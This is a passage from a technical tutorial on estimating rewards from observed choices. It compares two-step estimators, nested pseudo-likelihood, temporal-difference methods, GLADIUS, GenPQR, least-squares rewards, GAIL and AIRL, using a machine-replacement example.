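Sanghvi and colleagues group these estimators with others that maximise the likelihood of a softmax policy but differ in what they assume the agent will do from the next period onwards. The nested fixed point algorithm and maximum causal entropy IRL assume that the agent will follow the optimal policy for the current guess of the reward, so they must solve the decision problem again for each new guess. Two-step methods assume that the agent will continue with the policy estimated from the data. A third group starts from that estimate and updates it a few times.

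Their proof that the first two methods are equivalent leaves out discounting, so every weight βᵗ equals one and the difference between the two likelihoods doesn't arise.

The methods that solve the decision problem for every candidate reward are slow. On a 64 by 64 grid, maximum causal entropy IRL took nearly three hours to train, while the simplest two-step method took 104 seconds. The slower methods do better with small samples when many states share a feature, because a feature total then takes little data to estimate, whereas a two-step method needs a decent estimate of the policy in each state. In a test where three features (path, obstacle and goal) described the whole grid, maximum causal entropy IRL did well with few demonstrations and the two-step methods did badly. When every state had its own feature, all the methods needed about 400 demonstrations to do well.

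### Updating the policy and the reward in turn

*Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (Zeng, Hong and Garcia, 2024) gives an algorithm for maximising the likelihood with weights βᵗ without fully solving the decision problem for each candidate reward. Each iteration improves the policy by one step under the current reward, then adjusts the reward by one step using the current policy.

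An estimator can update the reward using a policy that isn't yet optimal for it, as long as the reward changes slowly enough. A small change in the reward moves the optimal policy only a little, and each improvement step closes part of the gap, so the current policy can stay close to optimal.

Zeng and colleagues prove that the algorithm comes within a tolerance ε of a stationary point, where the gradient of the likelihood is zero, in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². They describe this as the first such guarantee for rewards that are nonlinear in their parameters. If the reward is a neural network, the stationary point may be only a local maximum of the likelihood. If the reward is linear, the algorithm approaches the maximum likelihood estimate, which they prove using the duality between entropy and likelihood derived above.

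The guarantee is about the likelihood, so it doesn't help to choose among the rewards in an equivalence class.

### The price of a full solution

All these methods become harder to use as the number of states grows. Rust's single mileage variable needed 90 states. Three variables with 90 values each would give 729,000 states. Unless the transitions had some structure to exploit, a single Newton step towards solving the problem for one candidate reward would then take about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, or more than four days at a trillion operations a second. The single-loop algorithm can replace the grid with an approximation such as a neural network, but this introduces some error.

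These methods also require information about where each action leads, including actions the expert rarely took. Zeng and colleagues' main algorithm requires either known transition probabilities or a simulator that samples from them. When only a fixed dataset is available, they describe an extension that first estimates the transitions and then penalises the reward estimate where the transition model is uncertain.

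The transition model can be wrong even in a simple problem. Rust assumed that each month's mileage is independent of the last. But in the raw odometer data, a bus that ran 100 miles more than usual in one month tended to run about 42 miles more than usual in the next. Rust kept the assumption because the effect was no longer significant at the 1% level after he sorted mileage into bins. If Zurcher knew which buses had a busy few months ahead and acted on it, some of the effect of that foresight would end up in the estimated cost of running an engine.

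## Estimators that recover values from observed choices and transitions

Observed choices already show how agents behave, so a researcher doesn't need to solve the decision problem for each candidate reward to predict their future behaviour. In 1993, Hotz and Miller proposed estimating that behaviour once and computing the values from it, which turns the search for the reward into an ordinary logit regression.

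### The two-step estimator

Suppose the reward is θ·f(s,a), a weighted sum of known features. The first step is to estimate the choice probabilities π̂(a|s), for example by counting how often owners replaced machines in each condition, and to estimate the transition law P in the same way.

The second step uses the fact that an owner who follows π̂ from next period onwards collects a predictable amount of each feature. Let F(s,a) be the discounted feature total that begins with action a, and G(s,a) the discounted total of the payoff shocks from next period onwards. The average shock on a chosen action is −log π(a|s), so

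F(s,a) = f(s,a) + β E[ F(s',a') | s,a ]

G(s,a) = β E[ G(s',a') − log π̂(a'|s') | s,a ],

where a' is the next action, drawn from π̂. Both equations are linear and neither contains θ, so the researcher solves them only once. The action values for any θ are then Q(s,a) = θ·F(s,a) + G(s,a), and the researcher picks the θ under which the softmax of these values best fits the observed choices.

For the machine, take β = 0.9, replacement probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, and a payoff of zero from replacing. Let x be the unknown payoff from running a new machine and y the payoff from running a worn one. Solving the equations for F and G gives these log-odds of keeping:

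- new machine: 0.14 + 0.43x + 0.35y
- worn machine: 0.14 − 0.57x + 1.35y.

The payoff from a worn machine affects the decision about a new one because a new machine, if kept, will be worn next period. The observed log-odds of 1.39 and 0 give x = 2.21 and y = 0.82, the same answer as the nested fixed point algorithm.

In a large problem, even one linear system may be too big to solve, so researchers often simulate future histories and average the totals. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) describes a version for anchor actions, in which the simulated owner must take the anchor action in every period because the linear equation for V follows the anchor and not the owner's usual policy. Simulations must also cover many periods when β is close to 1. With β = 0.99, the remaining future has less than 1% of the weight only after 459 periods, and any error in the estimated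 transitions affects all of them.

Some problems have a shortcut. Replacing a machine next period leads to a new one whatever its condition was, so everything after that cancels when we compare a new machine with a worn one. If replacement has the same payoff in both states,

V(new) − V(worn) = log π(replace|worn) − log π(replace|new) = log 2.5 ≈ 0.92.

Peter Arcidiacono and Robert Miller called this property *finite dependence* in 2011. It holds in any problem with an action that resets or ends the process. In these problems, the researcher needs transition probabilities for only a period or so ahead.

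### What rare actions do to the estimates

Two-step methods take logs of estimated probabilities, and the log of a small probability is hard to estimate. With n observations of a state, the standard error of log π̂ is roughly √((1−π)/(nπ)), where π is the true probability. With 100 observations, the standard error is 0.2 when π is 20% and about 1 when π is 1%.

A zero is worse because its log is infinite. Suppose that owners replaced none of the new machines in 100 periods and half of the worn ones. An analyst who anchors replacement at zero has to put some floor under the estimated probability, and the answer then depends on the floor:

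| Floor on π̂(replace\|new) | Running a new machine | Running a worn machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.12 | 3.52 |
| 0.1% | 12.50 | 5.59 |
| 0.01% | 16.88 | 7.67 |

The estimated payoff from running a worn machine more than doubles between the first row and the last, although the data on worn machines are plentiful and don't change. The analyst infers the value of having a new machine from how rarely owners replace new machines, and also uses that value in the calculation for worn machines.

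Following the owners' own policy instead of the anchor makes the value calculation much less sensitive to probabilities near zero. The calculation then multiplies the log of each probability by the probability itself, and −π log π goes to zero as π does. An action with a probability of 1% adds 0.05 to the average shock, and one with a probability of 0.1% adds 0.007. A reward formula with few parameters also helps because it doesn't have to reproduce an observed frequency of zero exactly, though the formula may be wrong.

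### Repeating the second step

In the machine example, the two-step estimator agreed with maximum likelihood because the model could reproduce both choice probabilities. The two generally differ when the model has fewer parameters. For the earlier analyst, who assumes that running a machine earns m whatever its condition, the maximum likelihood estimate of m from a long record was 0.47. The two-step estimate is 0.42 because it is calculated as if owners will go on replacing 20% of new machines and 50% of worn ones, and no value of m would lead them to do that.

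In 2002, Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira proposed *nested pseudo-likelihood*, which removes the inconsistency by repetition:

1. Start from choice probabilities estimated directly from the data.
2. Compute F and G under these probabilities, and fit θ by logit.
3. Replace the probabilities with the ones that the fitted model predicts.
4. Return to step 2 until the probabilities stop changing.

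In the example, the model fitted with m = 0.42 predicts a replacement probability of 38% in both states. Under those probabilities, the machine's condition does not affect its value, and refitting gives m = 0.47. Another round gives the same result. The algorithm has found the maximum likelihood estimate without solving the soft Bellman equation for a candidate reward.

It works because the softmax policy is the best one for an agent who receives the shocks (or the entropy bonus). Near the best policy, a small change in future behaviour has almost no effect on value, just as a small step near the top of a hill hardly changes one's height. For example, suppose the analyst uses the true payoffs of 2.21 and 0.82 but wrongly believes that owners will replace 30% of new machines in future, when the true figure is 20%. The model then predicts that they replace 19.7% today, an error of only 0.3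 percentage points.

At a fixed point of the algorithm, where the assumed and predicted probabilities agree, the first-order effect is zero. The derivative of the pseudo-likelihood in step 2 then equals the derivative of the true likelihood, so a θ that maximises one also satisfies the first-order condition for the other. That θ could still be only a local maximum, so it makes sense to try several starting points and keep the estimate with the highest likelihood.

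Aguirregabiria and Mira also proved that, if the model is right, the estimate from every round is as precise as maximum likelihood in very large samples. The number of rounds matters in small samples. In their applications, the second round gave much more precise estimates than the plain two-step estimator, and continuing to convergence added little.

Nested pseudo-likelihood still needs the transition law. This is often the hardest thing to estimate when the state has many continuous variables, because the researcher must learn a distribution of next states for every state and action.

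### One observed next state is not enough

A record of transitions contains draws from the transition law, so it is tempting to use the draws directly. Choose a function Q, let V(s) be its log-sum-exp, and define the *temporal-difference error* of a recorded transition as

δ = r(s,a) + β V(s') − Q(s,a).

If the action is an anchor, r(s,a) is known and the researcher can compute δ without a model of transitions. The average of δ over next states is the *Bellman error* B(s,a), which is zero for the correct Q. The obvious estimator would therefore be the Q that minimizes the average of δ².

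That estimator is biased. For any random number, the average of the square equals the square of the average plus the variance. Once the state and action are given, only V(s') varies in δ, so

E[ δ² | s,a ] = B(s,a)² + β² Var( V(s') | s,a ).

The variance term depends on Q and doesn't shrink with more data. Minimising δ² leaves some Bellman error because the variance term is smaller when Q gives the possible next states more similar values.

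To see how much this matters, suppose that replacement machines are unreliable and half of them are worn on arrival. Replacing earns nothing, keeping still leads to a worn machine, and the choice probabilities are as before. The true gap D between V(new) and V(worn) is 0.92. If the record has equally many replacements of new and worn machines, choosing the best average level of V leaves

¼ [ (0.92 − D)² + 0.81 D² ]

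as the mean squared temporal-difference error. The smallest value is at D = 0.92/1.81 = 0.51. Even with unlimited data, the analyst would find little more than half of the true gap, and would estimate the payoff from running a new machine at 1.41 instead of 1.80.

Researchers call this the *double-sampling problem*, because two independent next states from the same state and action would solve it. The product of their errors has expected value B(s,a)², with no variance term. In the two-state machine we have thousands of such pairs and can average over them. With continuous states, no state occurs twice, so the data contain no such pairs. If transitions are deterministic, the variance is zero and the problem disappears.

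### Temporal-difference estimation

In 2019, Karun Adusumilli and Dita Eckardt proposed two ways to run the two-step estimator without a transition model. Both estimate F and G from recorded sequences of state, action, next state and next action, and both avoid squaring the error in an equation that has the unknown function on both sides.

*Approximate value iteration* turns the problem into a series of regressions. The researcher takes the current guess for F, computes f(s,a) + βF(s',a') for every recorded transition, and regresses the results on (s,a), using any flexible method, to get the next guess. A regression estimates an average, so the randomness of the next state averages out. The current guess stays fixed during each regression, so the fit can't reduce the variance by flattening the values. With the unreliable machines, the same procedure applied to the anchor equation for V recovers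 the gap of 0.92 in the first round, and later rounds only correct the overall level.

The other approach, *linear semi-gradient*, approximates F by a weighted sum of chosen basis functions, φ(s,a)·w. After each transition it changes the weights by

α φ(s,a) [ f(s,a) + β φ(s',a')·w − φ(s,a)·w ],

where α is a small step size. It moves the prediction for the current state towards the target and ignores the fact that changing w also moves the target. The error appears in this formula without a square, so it averages out correctly. Since everything is linear, the researcher can also solve for the final weights directly from one small system of equations.

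Neither approach is certain to converge, and Kang gives an example in which the linear version diverges. There are two states, no rewards, and β = 0.99. State 1 leads to state 2, and state 2 leads to itself. The basis function is 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, so the estimated values are w and 2w, and the correct weight is w = 0. In state 1 the target is 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w, which is further from zero than the current value w. If 99% of the data come from state 1, each update on average multiplies w by a number slightly above 1, and w grows without limit.

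The updates fail to converge here because the states in the data don't follow the process's long-run distribution, which is entirely on state 2. When the data do follow the long-run distribution of the policy used in the equation, next states have the same distribution as current states. Averaging over next states then can't increase the mean squared error, and discounting reduces it, so the updates converge.

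Kang argues that Adusumilli and Eckardt's methods can fail in this way, but the criticism applies to a version rewritten for anchor actions, which uses only the transitions in which owners took the anchor action. When that action is replacement, the data don't match the policy of always taking it, because most recorded replacements are of worn machines, while someone who always replaced the machine would always have a new one. The recursions for F and G in the 2019 paper follow the action that the agent took next. For these, a long record of ordinary behaviour has the right distribution, and the convergence argument applies to the linear method. A short panel that begins in unusual states, such as a fleet of brand new buses, would be less safe.

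Even if the method converges, its limit differs from the true F when the basis functions can't represent F. Kang also shows that a popular remedy from deep reinforcement learning, in which a slowly updated copy of the network supplies the targets, doesn't change this. If each copy stays fixed until the regression has converged, the procedure is approximate value iteration.

Flexible regression estimates of F and G converge slowly, and their error would normally carry over to θ. Adusumilli and Eckardt therefore correct the score, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to θ, by adding each transition's temporal-difference error multiplied by a weight. The temporal-difference error averages zero when F and G are right, so the correction adds no bias. When F and G are slightly wrong, the weights make the change in the correction cancel the change in the original score. The researcher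 finds the weights by solving a recursion that runs backwards in time, because an error in the value of one state also affects the states that lead to it. The remaining error consists mostly of products of errors, as in the corrected estimator for comparing policies. The estimates of the reward parameters then converge at the usual rate for parametric models, and the researcher can compute ordinary standard errors.

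This result applies to a reward with a fixed, finite list of parameters. It would not give a standard error for a reward that is a neural network.

### Estimating and subtracting the variance

GLADIUS takes on the squared error directly. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL and Dynamic Discrete Choice Model*, start from the observation that a variance is the smallest mean squared error with which a single number can predict a random one. They therefore train a second function, ζ(s,a), to predict V(s'), and use its squared error to estimate the term that has to come off:

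B(s,a)² = E[ δ² | s,a ] − β² min over ζ of E[ (V(s') − ζ)² | s,a ].

The full objective combines this with the likelihood of the choices. For each recorded transition it contains

−log π_Q(a|s) + 1[a = a₀] { δ² − β² (V(s') − ζ(s,a))² },

where π_Q is the softmax of Q, a₀ is the anchor action, and 1[a = a₀] equals 1 for anchor transitions and 0 for all others. The algorithm alternates between two steps on small batches of data:

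1. Hold Q fixed and adjust ζ to predict V(s') better.
2. Hold ζ fixed and adjust Q to reduce the objective.

At the end, the reward is r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − βζ(s,a) for every action, since ζ(s,a) estimates the expected value of the next state.

The likelihood term in the objective determines the gaps between action values in each state but not their level. The penalty term fixes the level through the Bellman equation at the anchor, the only action whose reward the researcher knows. The correct Q minimises both terms, so their relative weight doesn't matter with unlimited data. The weight can matter in a finite sample, where the researcher trades a better fit to the choices against a smaller Bellman error.

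The longer expression keeps V(s') because the derivative of V(s') accounts for the effect of Q on next period's value. Once ζ is accurate, the slope is on average exactly that of the squared Bellman error, even though each transition has only one next state. Replacing V(s') with ζ and squaring r + βζ − Q would give the same value once ζ is accurate, but the wrong slope, because holding ζ fixed ignores this effect, as in the semi-gradient method.

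If transitions are deterministic there is no variance to subtract, and the algorithm drops ζ.

Kang and colleagues prove that the algorithm reaches a global optimum, using the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition*. This condition requires the squared slope of the objective to be at least some constant times the gap between its current value and its lowest value. The objective may still curve in complicated ways, but it is flat only at the bottom. The root mean squared error of Q then has two parts. One falls like N^(−1/2) with the number of observations N, so halving it takes four times the data. The other falls at best like T^(−1/4) with the number of iterations T, so halving it takes at least sixteen times the iterations.

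The proof assumes that the chosen family of functions contains the true Q, and that changing the parameters can move its predictions at the observed points in enough independent ways. Linear functions satisfy the second assumption with enough data, and so do sufficiently wide neural networks near a random initialization. The paper's bus simulations used networks with two hidden layers of ten units each. These networks recovered the reward well, but the theorem probably doesn't explain why, since "sufficiently wide" usually means more than ten units.

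The anchor also has to appear in the data. In a state where owners replace one machine in a thousand, only one transition in a thousand contributes to the penalty, so the network's estimate of the level of Q there has to rely on data from other states.

Researchers can also study some counterfactuals without a transition model. To predict the effect of a subsidy, they can add it to the estimated reward and run a standard algorithm for learning from fixed data on the recorded transitions. If the way machines wear changes, the recorded transitions no longer apply, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers then need a transition model.

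### Classification followed by regressions

The log-policy reward suggests a simpler route. It already fits the choices perfectly, so the only remaining task is to find the potential that makes it satisfy the researcher's normalisation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* does this with a method called GenPQR. The researcher supplies a reference policy μ and its average reward g(s) in each state, as described earlier, with an ordinary anchor as a special case. The steps are:

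1. Fit any probabilistic classifier that predicts the action from the state, and take the log of its predictions.
2. Treat log π̂(a|s) − g(s) as if it were a reward, and estimate the action value Q_μ(s,a) of taking action a now and following μ afterwards.
3. Subtract the μ-average of Q_μ in each state, and add g(s).

For step 2, the researcher can start with Q_μ = 0 and repeatedly regress

log π̂(a|s) − g(s) + β Σ μ(a'|s') Q_μ(s',a')

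on the state and action, always using the previous round's Q_μ on the right. This is approximate value iteration again, and it avoids the double-sampling bias for the same reason.

With the original machine, let μ be "always replace" and g be zero. Under the log-policy reward, the value of always replacing is −16.09 from a new machine and −15.18 from a worn one, the negatives of the true state values. Keeping a new machine once and replacing afterwards has the value log 0.8 − 0.9 × 15.18 = −13.88. This is 2.21 higher than −16.09, which matches the payoff we found before.

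GenPQR's regressions can use every recorded transition, whatever the action. DeepPQR estimates the anchor's value from anchor transitions alone, so it does worse when the anchor is rare. The paper compared the two methods on simulated data, using the same estimated policy for both. With 200 histories and the anchor making up 16% of choices, the mean squared error of the reward was 2.60 for DeepPQR and 0.91 for GenPQR. With 2,500 histories and the anchor making up 25%, the errors were close, at 0.70 and 0.60. Increasing the number of actions from 5 to 40 raised DeepPQR's error above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

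Another experiment used a separate sample of outcomes that didn't record the actions, like the trade association's profit figures. With 20 actions and 5,000 of these extra histories, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with an ordinary anchor and 2.25 for DeepPQR. The extra data replaced an assumption about one action and also made the estimate more accurate. All of these simulations had deterministic transitions, though, so they don't show how well the regressions work when next states are noisy.

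The theory behind GenPQR makes the data requirements explicit. Let C be the largest ratio μ(a|s)/π(a|s), and measure errors by their root mean square over the recorded states and actions. Then

reward error ≤ √C { error in Q_μ + (1 + β√K/(1−β)) × error in log π̂ },

where K is a constant that measures how well the data cover the states and actions μ would lead to. If μ is an anchor that owners choose 1% of the time in some state, √C is at least 10. If μ is the owners' own policy, C is 1. When β is 0.99, the factor 1/(1−β) is 100. The error in log π̂ can itself be large when some choices are rare. If p is the smallest choice probability, the bound on that error grows like 1/√p.

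One of the coverage conditions requires that someone who followed the reference policy μ forever would keep visiting every state that appears as a next state in the data. For the machine, "always replace" fails this condition because the owner never has a worn machine, and "always keep" fails because the owner never has a new one. The bound therefore does not apply to the most natural anchor in Rust's bus problem, even though the method gives the right answer for the machine. A reference policy that mixes keeping and replacing would satisfy the condition.

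The regressions also need a family of functions in which applying one round of the recursion to any member gives something close to another member. Otherwise, approximation errors build up from round to round, even if the family contains the final Q_μ. GLADIUS avoids this requirement, but its network must satisfy the stronger conditions that make gradient descent reach the global optimum.

### How fast any method can learn the reward

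Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, ask how much data it takes to recover a reward when the researcher doesn't know its form. Of all the rewards that fit the expert's policy, they choose the one with the smallest mean square, weighting each state and action by how often the expert visits it in the long run. This reward always exists and is unique, so they don't need an anchor.

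For the machine, this *least-squares reward* looks like this:

| | Keep | Replace |
|---|---|---|
| New machine | 0.16 | −1.01 |
| Worn machine | −0.06 | 0.15 |

Under this reward, a worn machine is worth 0.24 more to its owner than a new one, so owners would lose if machines became more durable. The reward is a well-defined target for estimation, but there is no economic reason to think that owners' payoffs are as close to zero as possible.

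The estimator first fits the policy by maximum likelihood, with an optional penalty for complexity, and then finds the least-squares reward for the fitted policy. If the transitions and the expert's long-run distribution are known, the second step is a projection. A projection never moves two points further apart, so this step never increases the error in log π̂, and the estimator's error bound doesn't contain the factor 1/(1−β) found in GenPQR's. That factor comes partly from GenPQR's normalisation, which has economic meaning but makes the level of the anchored reward depend on the whole future of the anchor.

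The observations come from one continuing history, so they are not independent. Belomestny and colleagues account for this with the *mixing time* τ, roughly the number of periods beyond which the current state is little help in predicting future states. A record of 10,000 periods with a mixing time of 20 carries about as much information as 500 independent observations.

Suppose that the state has d continuous variables and that the action values have k derivatives, loosely speaking. Up to logarithmic factors, the root mean squared error of the estimated reward then falls like

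(τ/N)^(k/(2k+d)).

Halving the error takes about 5.7 times as much data with two derivatives (k = 2) and one state variable (d = 1), and 128 times as much with ten state variables. In the worst case, no estimator's error can shrink faster than N^(−k/(2k+d)), even if the estimator is given the potential and has to estimate only the log-policy part.

The N^(−1/2) rate for GLADIUS holds for a fixed family of functions that contains the true one, while the slower rate in this lower bound applies when the researcher knows only that the true function is smooth. Avoiding a transition model removes one source of slow learning, but the choice probabilities still depend on every state variable that matters to the agent. A method can do well with a hundred state variables if most of them are irrelevant or the structure is simple, but no theorem guarantees good performance in general.

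When the transitions are unknown, the projection must also be approximated. Belomestny and colleagues represent the effect of transitions with a limited number of basis functions, and the resulting error brings back a factor of 1/(1−β). Their equations also contain products of two averages over next states, which creates the double-sampling problem. They address this by updating two sets of estimates at different speeds. The fast set tracks the averages, and the slow set uses them to move towards the reward. GLADIUS divides the estimation between ζ and Q in a similar way.

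### Comparing the requirements

| Method | Needs a transition model | What fixes the reward's level | Main requirements | Measure of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step estimator | Yes | Reward formula or anchor | Enough choices in every state | Standard errors that allow for the first step |
| Nested pseudo-likelihood | Yes | Reward formula | A correct formula | Standard errors, as for maximum likelihood |
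| Temporal-difference estimation | No | Reward formula | Data that match long-run behaviour; suitable basis functions or regressions | Standard errors, with the corrected score |
| GLADIUS | No | Anchor | Anchor choices across the states; a well-behaved family containing Q | Error rate |
| GenPQR | No | Reference policy | Data that cover the reference policy; a family suited to repeated regression | Error bound |
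| Least-squares reward | Only for the exact version | Smallest mean square | Fast mixing; no very rare actions; smooth action values | Error bound |

An error rate describes how quickly an estimate improves, but it contains unknown constants, so it can't provide a confidence interval for a particular data set. An economist who has to report the uncertainty in a replacement cost would therefore do better with a reward formula and one of the first three methods. The flexible methods are more useful when nobody can write down a credible formula or when the state is too large for a transition model.

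Standard errors leave out uncertainty about the normalisation. With 100 recorded periods in each state and the payoff from replacement normalised to zero, the two-step estimate of the payoff from running a new machine is 2.21, with a standard error of 0.44. Nearly all of that standard error comes from observing only 20 replacements of new machines. Overlooking the disposal fee on worn machines, as in the earlier example, would bias the estimate by a further 0.45. A record a hundred times as long would cut the standard error to 0.04 but would not reduce this bias.

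## Estimators that match the expert's visits to states and actions

Maximum causal entropy IRL finds a reward under which the model collects the same discounted feature totals as the expert. If each state-action pair has its own feature, equal to 1 at that pair and 0 elsewhere, matching the totals means visiting every pair as often as the expert does. Machine learning researchers built a family of methods on this idea, mostly to train robots and simulated animals, and economists have since adapted one of them.

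### What visits contain

The *occupancy measure* of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair:

d(s,a) = (1 − β) Σ βᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), with the sum running over periods t.

The factor 1 − β makes the frequencies add up to one. Averaging any reward over d and dividing by 1 − β gives the policy's total discounted reward. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same total under every reward function, including the expert's unknown one.

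The occupancy measure also contains the policy, since π(a|s) is d(s,a) divided by the sum of d(s,b) over actions b. Conversely, the policy, the transitions and the starting state determine the occupancy measure. Matching visits exactly is therefore the same as matching the choice probabilities in every state the expert visits, and it can't reveal more about the reward than those probabilities do. In practice, matching visits differs from behavioural cloning because small errors in copied choices can lead an imitator into states the expert never entered, and a method that compares visits penalises this.

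### Generative adversarial imitation learning

With millions of states, d is too large to tabulate. In 2016, Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon proposed generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which instead uses a classifier to compare the expert's visits with the imitator's. Given a state-action pair (s,a), the classifier estimates the probability D(s,a) that the pair came from the expert rather than the imitator. Training alternates between improving the classifier and using reinforcement learning to make the imitator's behaviour harder to distinguish from the expert's.

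For a fixed imitator, the classifier maximises the average of log D over the expert's pairs plus the average of log(1 − D) over the imitator's. At each pair, this means maximising d_E log D + d_π log(1 − D), where d_E and d_π are the two occupancy measures. Setting the derivative to zero gives

D(s,a) = d_E(s,a) / (d_E(s,a) + d_π(s,a)),

so the log-odds of D are log(d_E/d_π). Putting this D back into the objective gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions that is zero only when they are equal. Making the best classifier as bad as possible therefore brings the imitator's visits into line with the expert's.

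In this example, the machine owners are the experts. They start with a new machine, and they replace new machines with probability 0.2 and worn ones with probability 0.5. β is 0.9. The first imitator replaces the machine with probability 0.5 in both states.

| | Owners' visits | Imitator's visits | D | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a new machine | 0.346 | 0.275 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Replace a new machine | 0.087 | 0.275 | 0.24 | −1.16 |
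| Keep a worn machine | 0.283 | 0.225 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Replace a worn machine | 0.283 | 0.225 | 0.56 | 0.23 |

The log-odds serve as the imitator's reward for the next round, and they correctly discourage it from replacing new machines. But they give only a direction for improvement, because an imitator that optimised them fully, with an entropy weight of 1, would overshoot and replace 15% of new machines and 42% of worn ones. Training therefore takes small steps and updates the classifier between them.

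Once the imitator matches the owners, GAIL's classifier D is 1/2 and its log-odds are zero for every state-action pair. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give this as the reason the classifier is unsuitable as a reward. A new agent trained with these log-odds as its reward would choose actions at random.

Saving an earlier score doesn't help, because it compares the owners with an imitator that no longer exists. Both sets of visits also depend on how machines wear. Rawat and Rust point out that the score therefore depends on the training environment and fails when that environment changes.

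Reinforcement learning programs often estimate a Q alongside the policy, but Kang shows why matching visits doesn't justify computing a reward from that Q. Matching constrains the Bellman error of a candidate Q only on average over the visits, so a large positive error in one state can cancel a negative one elsewhere. Recovering a reward requires the Bellman equation to hold at each state and action.

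GAIL also has to run the imitator to observe which states and actions it visits. A robotics laboratory can do this in a simulator, but an economist can't let a partly trained imitator run the Madison bus fleet. Some later methods instead estimate the ratio of visits from a fixed record. Kang describes their results as mixed and cites Li and colleagues (2022), who found that differences in network design and regularisation could explain all of the gains over a strong behavioural-cloning baseline.

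### A classifier with a reward inside it

Adversarial IRL (AIRL), the method that Fu and colleagues proposed, keeps the contest but gives the classifier a particular form. It starts from a score for each transition,

f(s,a,s') = g(s,a) + βh(s') − h(s),

where g and h are functions to be learned. The hope is that g will be the reward and that h will absorb any potential shaping. (In the notation used earlier, the potential Φ is −h.) The classifier is

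D(s,a,s') = exp f(s,a,s') / (exp f(s,a,s') + π(a|s)),

where π is the imitator's current policy. Its log-odds are f(s,a,s') − log π(a|s). The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Run the imitator and record its transitions.
2. Adjust g and h so that D separates the expert's transitions from the imitator's.
3. Improve the imitator by reinforcement learning, with f − log π as its reward.

Step 3 is the familiar entropy-regularised problem, with f as the reward.

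An earlier design by Finn and colleagues classified whole histories instead of single transitions. The log-odds of a history are the sum of f − log π over its periods, plus a constant. AIRL keeps only one term of that sum, which made training much more stable. On a simulated four-legged robot called the ant, the whole-history version scored 461, AIRL scored 1,239, and the expert scored 1,538.

Kang warns that the one-period classifier is a convenient substitute and doesn't follow exactly from the classifier for histories. The best possible classifier of single pairs has log-odds log(d_E/d_π). A score flexible enough to match it would be

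f = log π_E(a|s) + log( d_E(s)/d_π(s) ),

where π_E is the expert's policy and d(s) is the frequency of visits to state s. Until the imitator visits states as often as the expert, the score therefore mixes the expert's choices with the imitator's mistakes.

At a perfect equilibrium the second term disappears. D is then 1/2 everywhere, which requires exp f to equal π, and π is now the expert's policy. The result is

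f(s,a,s') = log π_E(a|s).

This is the log-policy reward again. Unlike GAIL's final score, it isn't zero, because the classifier's formula includes the imitator's probabilities separately, so f represents the expert's. But as Kang stresses, it contains no more information than the choice probabilities, which an economist could estimate with an ordinary classifier, without adversarial training. AIRL recovers a reward only if log π splits uniquely into g and h.

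### When the split is unique

Fu and colleagues prove that it is unique under four conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state, and so does g.
- Transitions are deterministic.
- The states are connected in the sense explained below.
- Training reaches the perfect equilibrium.

Write r(s) for the true reward and V(s) for the true state value. The soft Bellman equation gives log π(a|s) = r(s) + βV(s') − V(s), where s' is the state that action a leads to. At the equilibrium, the score equals log π, so

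g(s) + βh(s') − h(s) = r(s) + βV(s') − V(s).

Let Δ be the difference h − V. Rearranging gives

g(s) − r(s) − Δ(s) = −βΔ(s').

The left-hand side depends on s but not on the action. If two actions in s lead to different states, Δ must therefore be the same in both. Call two states *linked* if some state leads to both of them in one step. The connectedness condition says that every state can be reached in one step from somewhere, and that a chain of links joins any two states. Δ is then the same number c everywhere, and the equation becomes

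g(s) = r(s) + (1 − β)c.

So g is the true reward plus a constant, and h is the true state value plus a constant.

The machine meets the connectedness condition because a new machine can be either new or worn next period. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that owners keep machines 40% of the time whatever their condition. The scores for a new machine are

- keep: g(new) + 0.9h(worn) − h(new) = log 0.4
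- replace: g(new) + 0.9h(new) − h(new) = log 0.6.

Subtracting the first from the second gives 0.9[h(new) − h(worn)] = 0.405, so h is 0.45 higher for a new machine. Replacing leads to a new machine from either state and has the same probability in both, so g − h is also the same in both. A new machine therefore earns 0.45 more per period than a worn one, as we found before without a classifier.

### Without each condition

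If g can depend on the action, then for any function h, some g gives exactly the right score. These functions g make up the whole equivalence class of rewards that fit the expert's choices, with h in place of the unknown state value, so the form of the classifier removes none of the ambiguity. The recovered reward depends on the starting values and the details of training.

Fu and colleagues saw this in a test with 16 states, four actions and randomly drawn transition matrices, where the true reward was 1 for acting in one state and 0 elsewhere. AIRL recovered the true reward when g depended only on the state, but returned a shaped version when g could also depend on the action. After they changed the transitions, an agent trained on the recovered reward did as well as possible, while one trained on the shaped one did little better than a random policy.

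Researchers still use the action-dependent form when actions clearly matter. The 2026 paper *Understanding electricity consumption behaviour through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applies it to households, whose only action in the model is to change their consumption from one period to the next. The paper acknowledges that the shaped form doesn't identify a unique reward. EconIRL's *Choosing and Comparing Estimators* advises reading such a score as evidence about behaviour, not as a structural reward.

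If g is state-only, the proof doesn't apply to the original machine owners, whose true reward depends on actions. As we saw earlier, no state-only reward fits their behavior, so an imitator trained on one can never match them.

Random transitions cause two problems. The target log π(a|s) doesn't depend on which next state happens to occur, but the score does, through h(s'). In general, the two can then be equal only on average, and the classifier's training doesn't aim for the right average. Suppose that the imitator already behaves exactly like the expert, and write x for the log-odds f − log π. The classifier's loss on one expert transition and one identical imitator transition is

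log(2 + eˣ + e⁻ˣ) ≈ log 4 + x²/4.

Minimising this is nearly the same as minimising a squared temporal-difference error, so it brings back the double-sampling bias.

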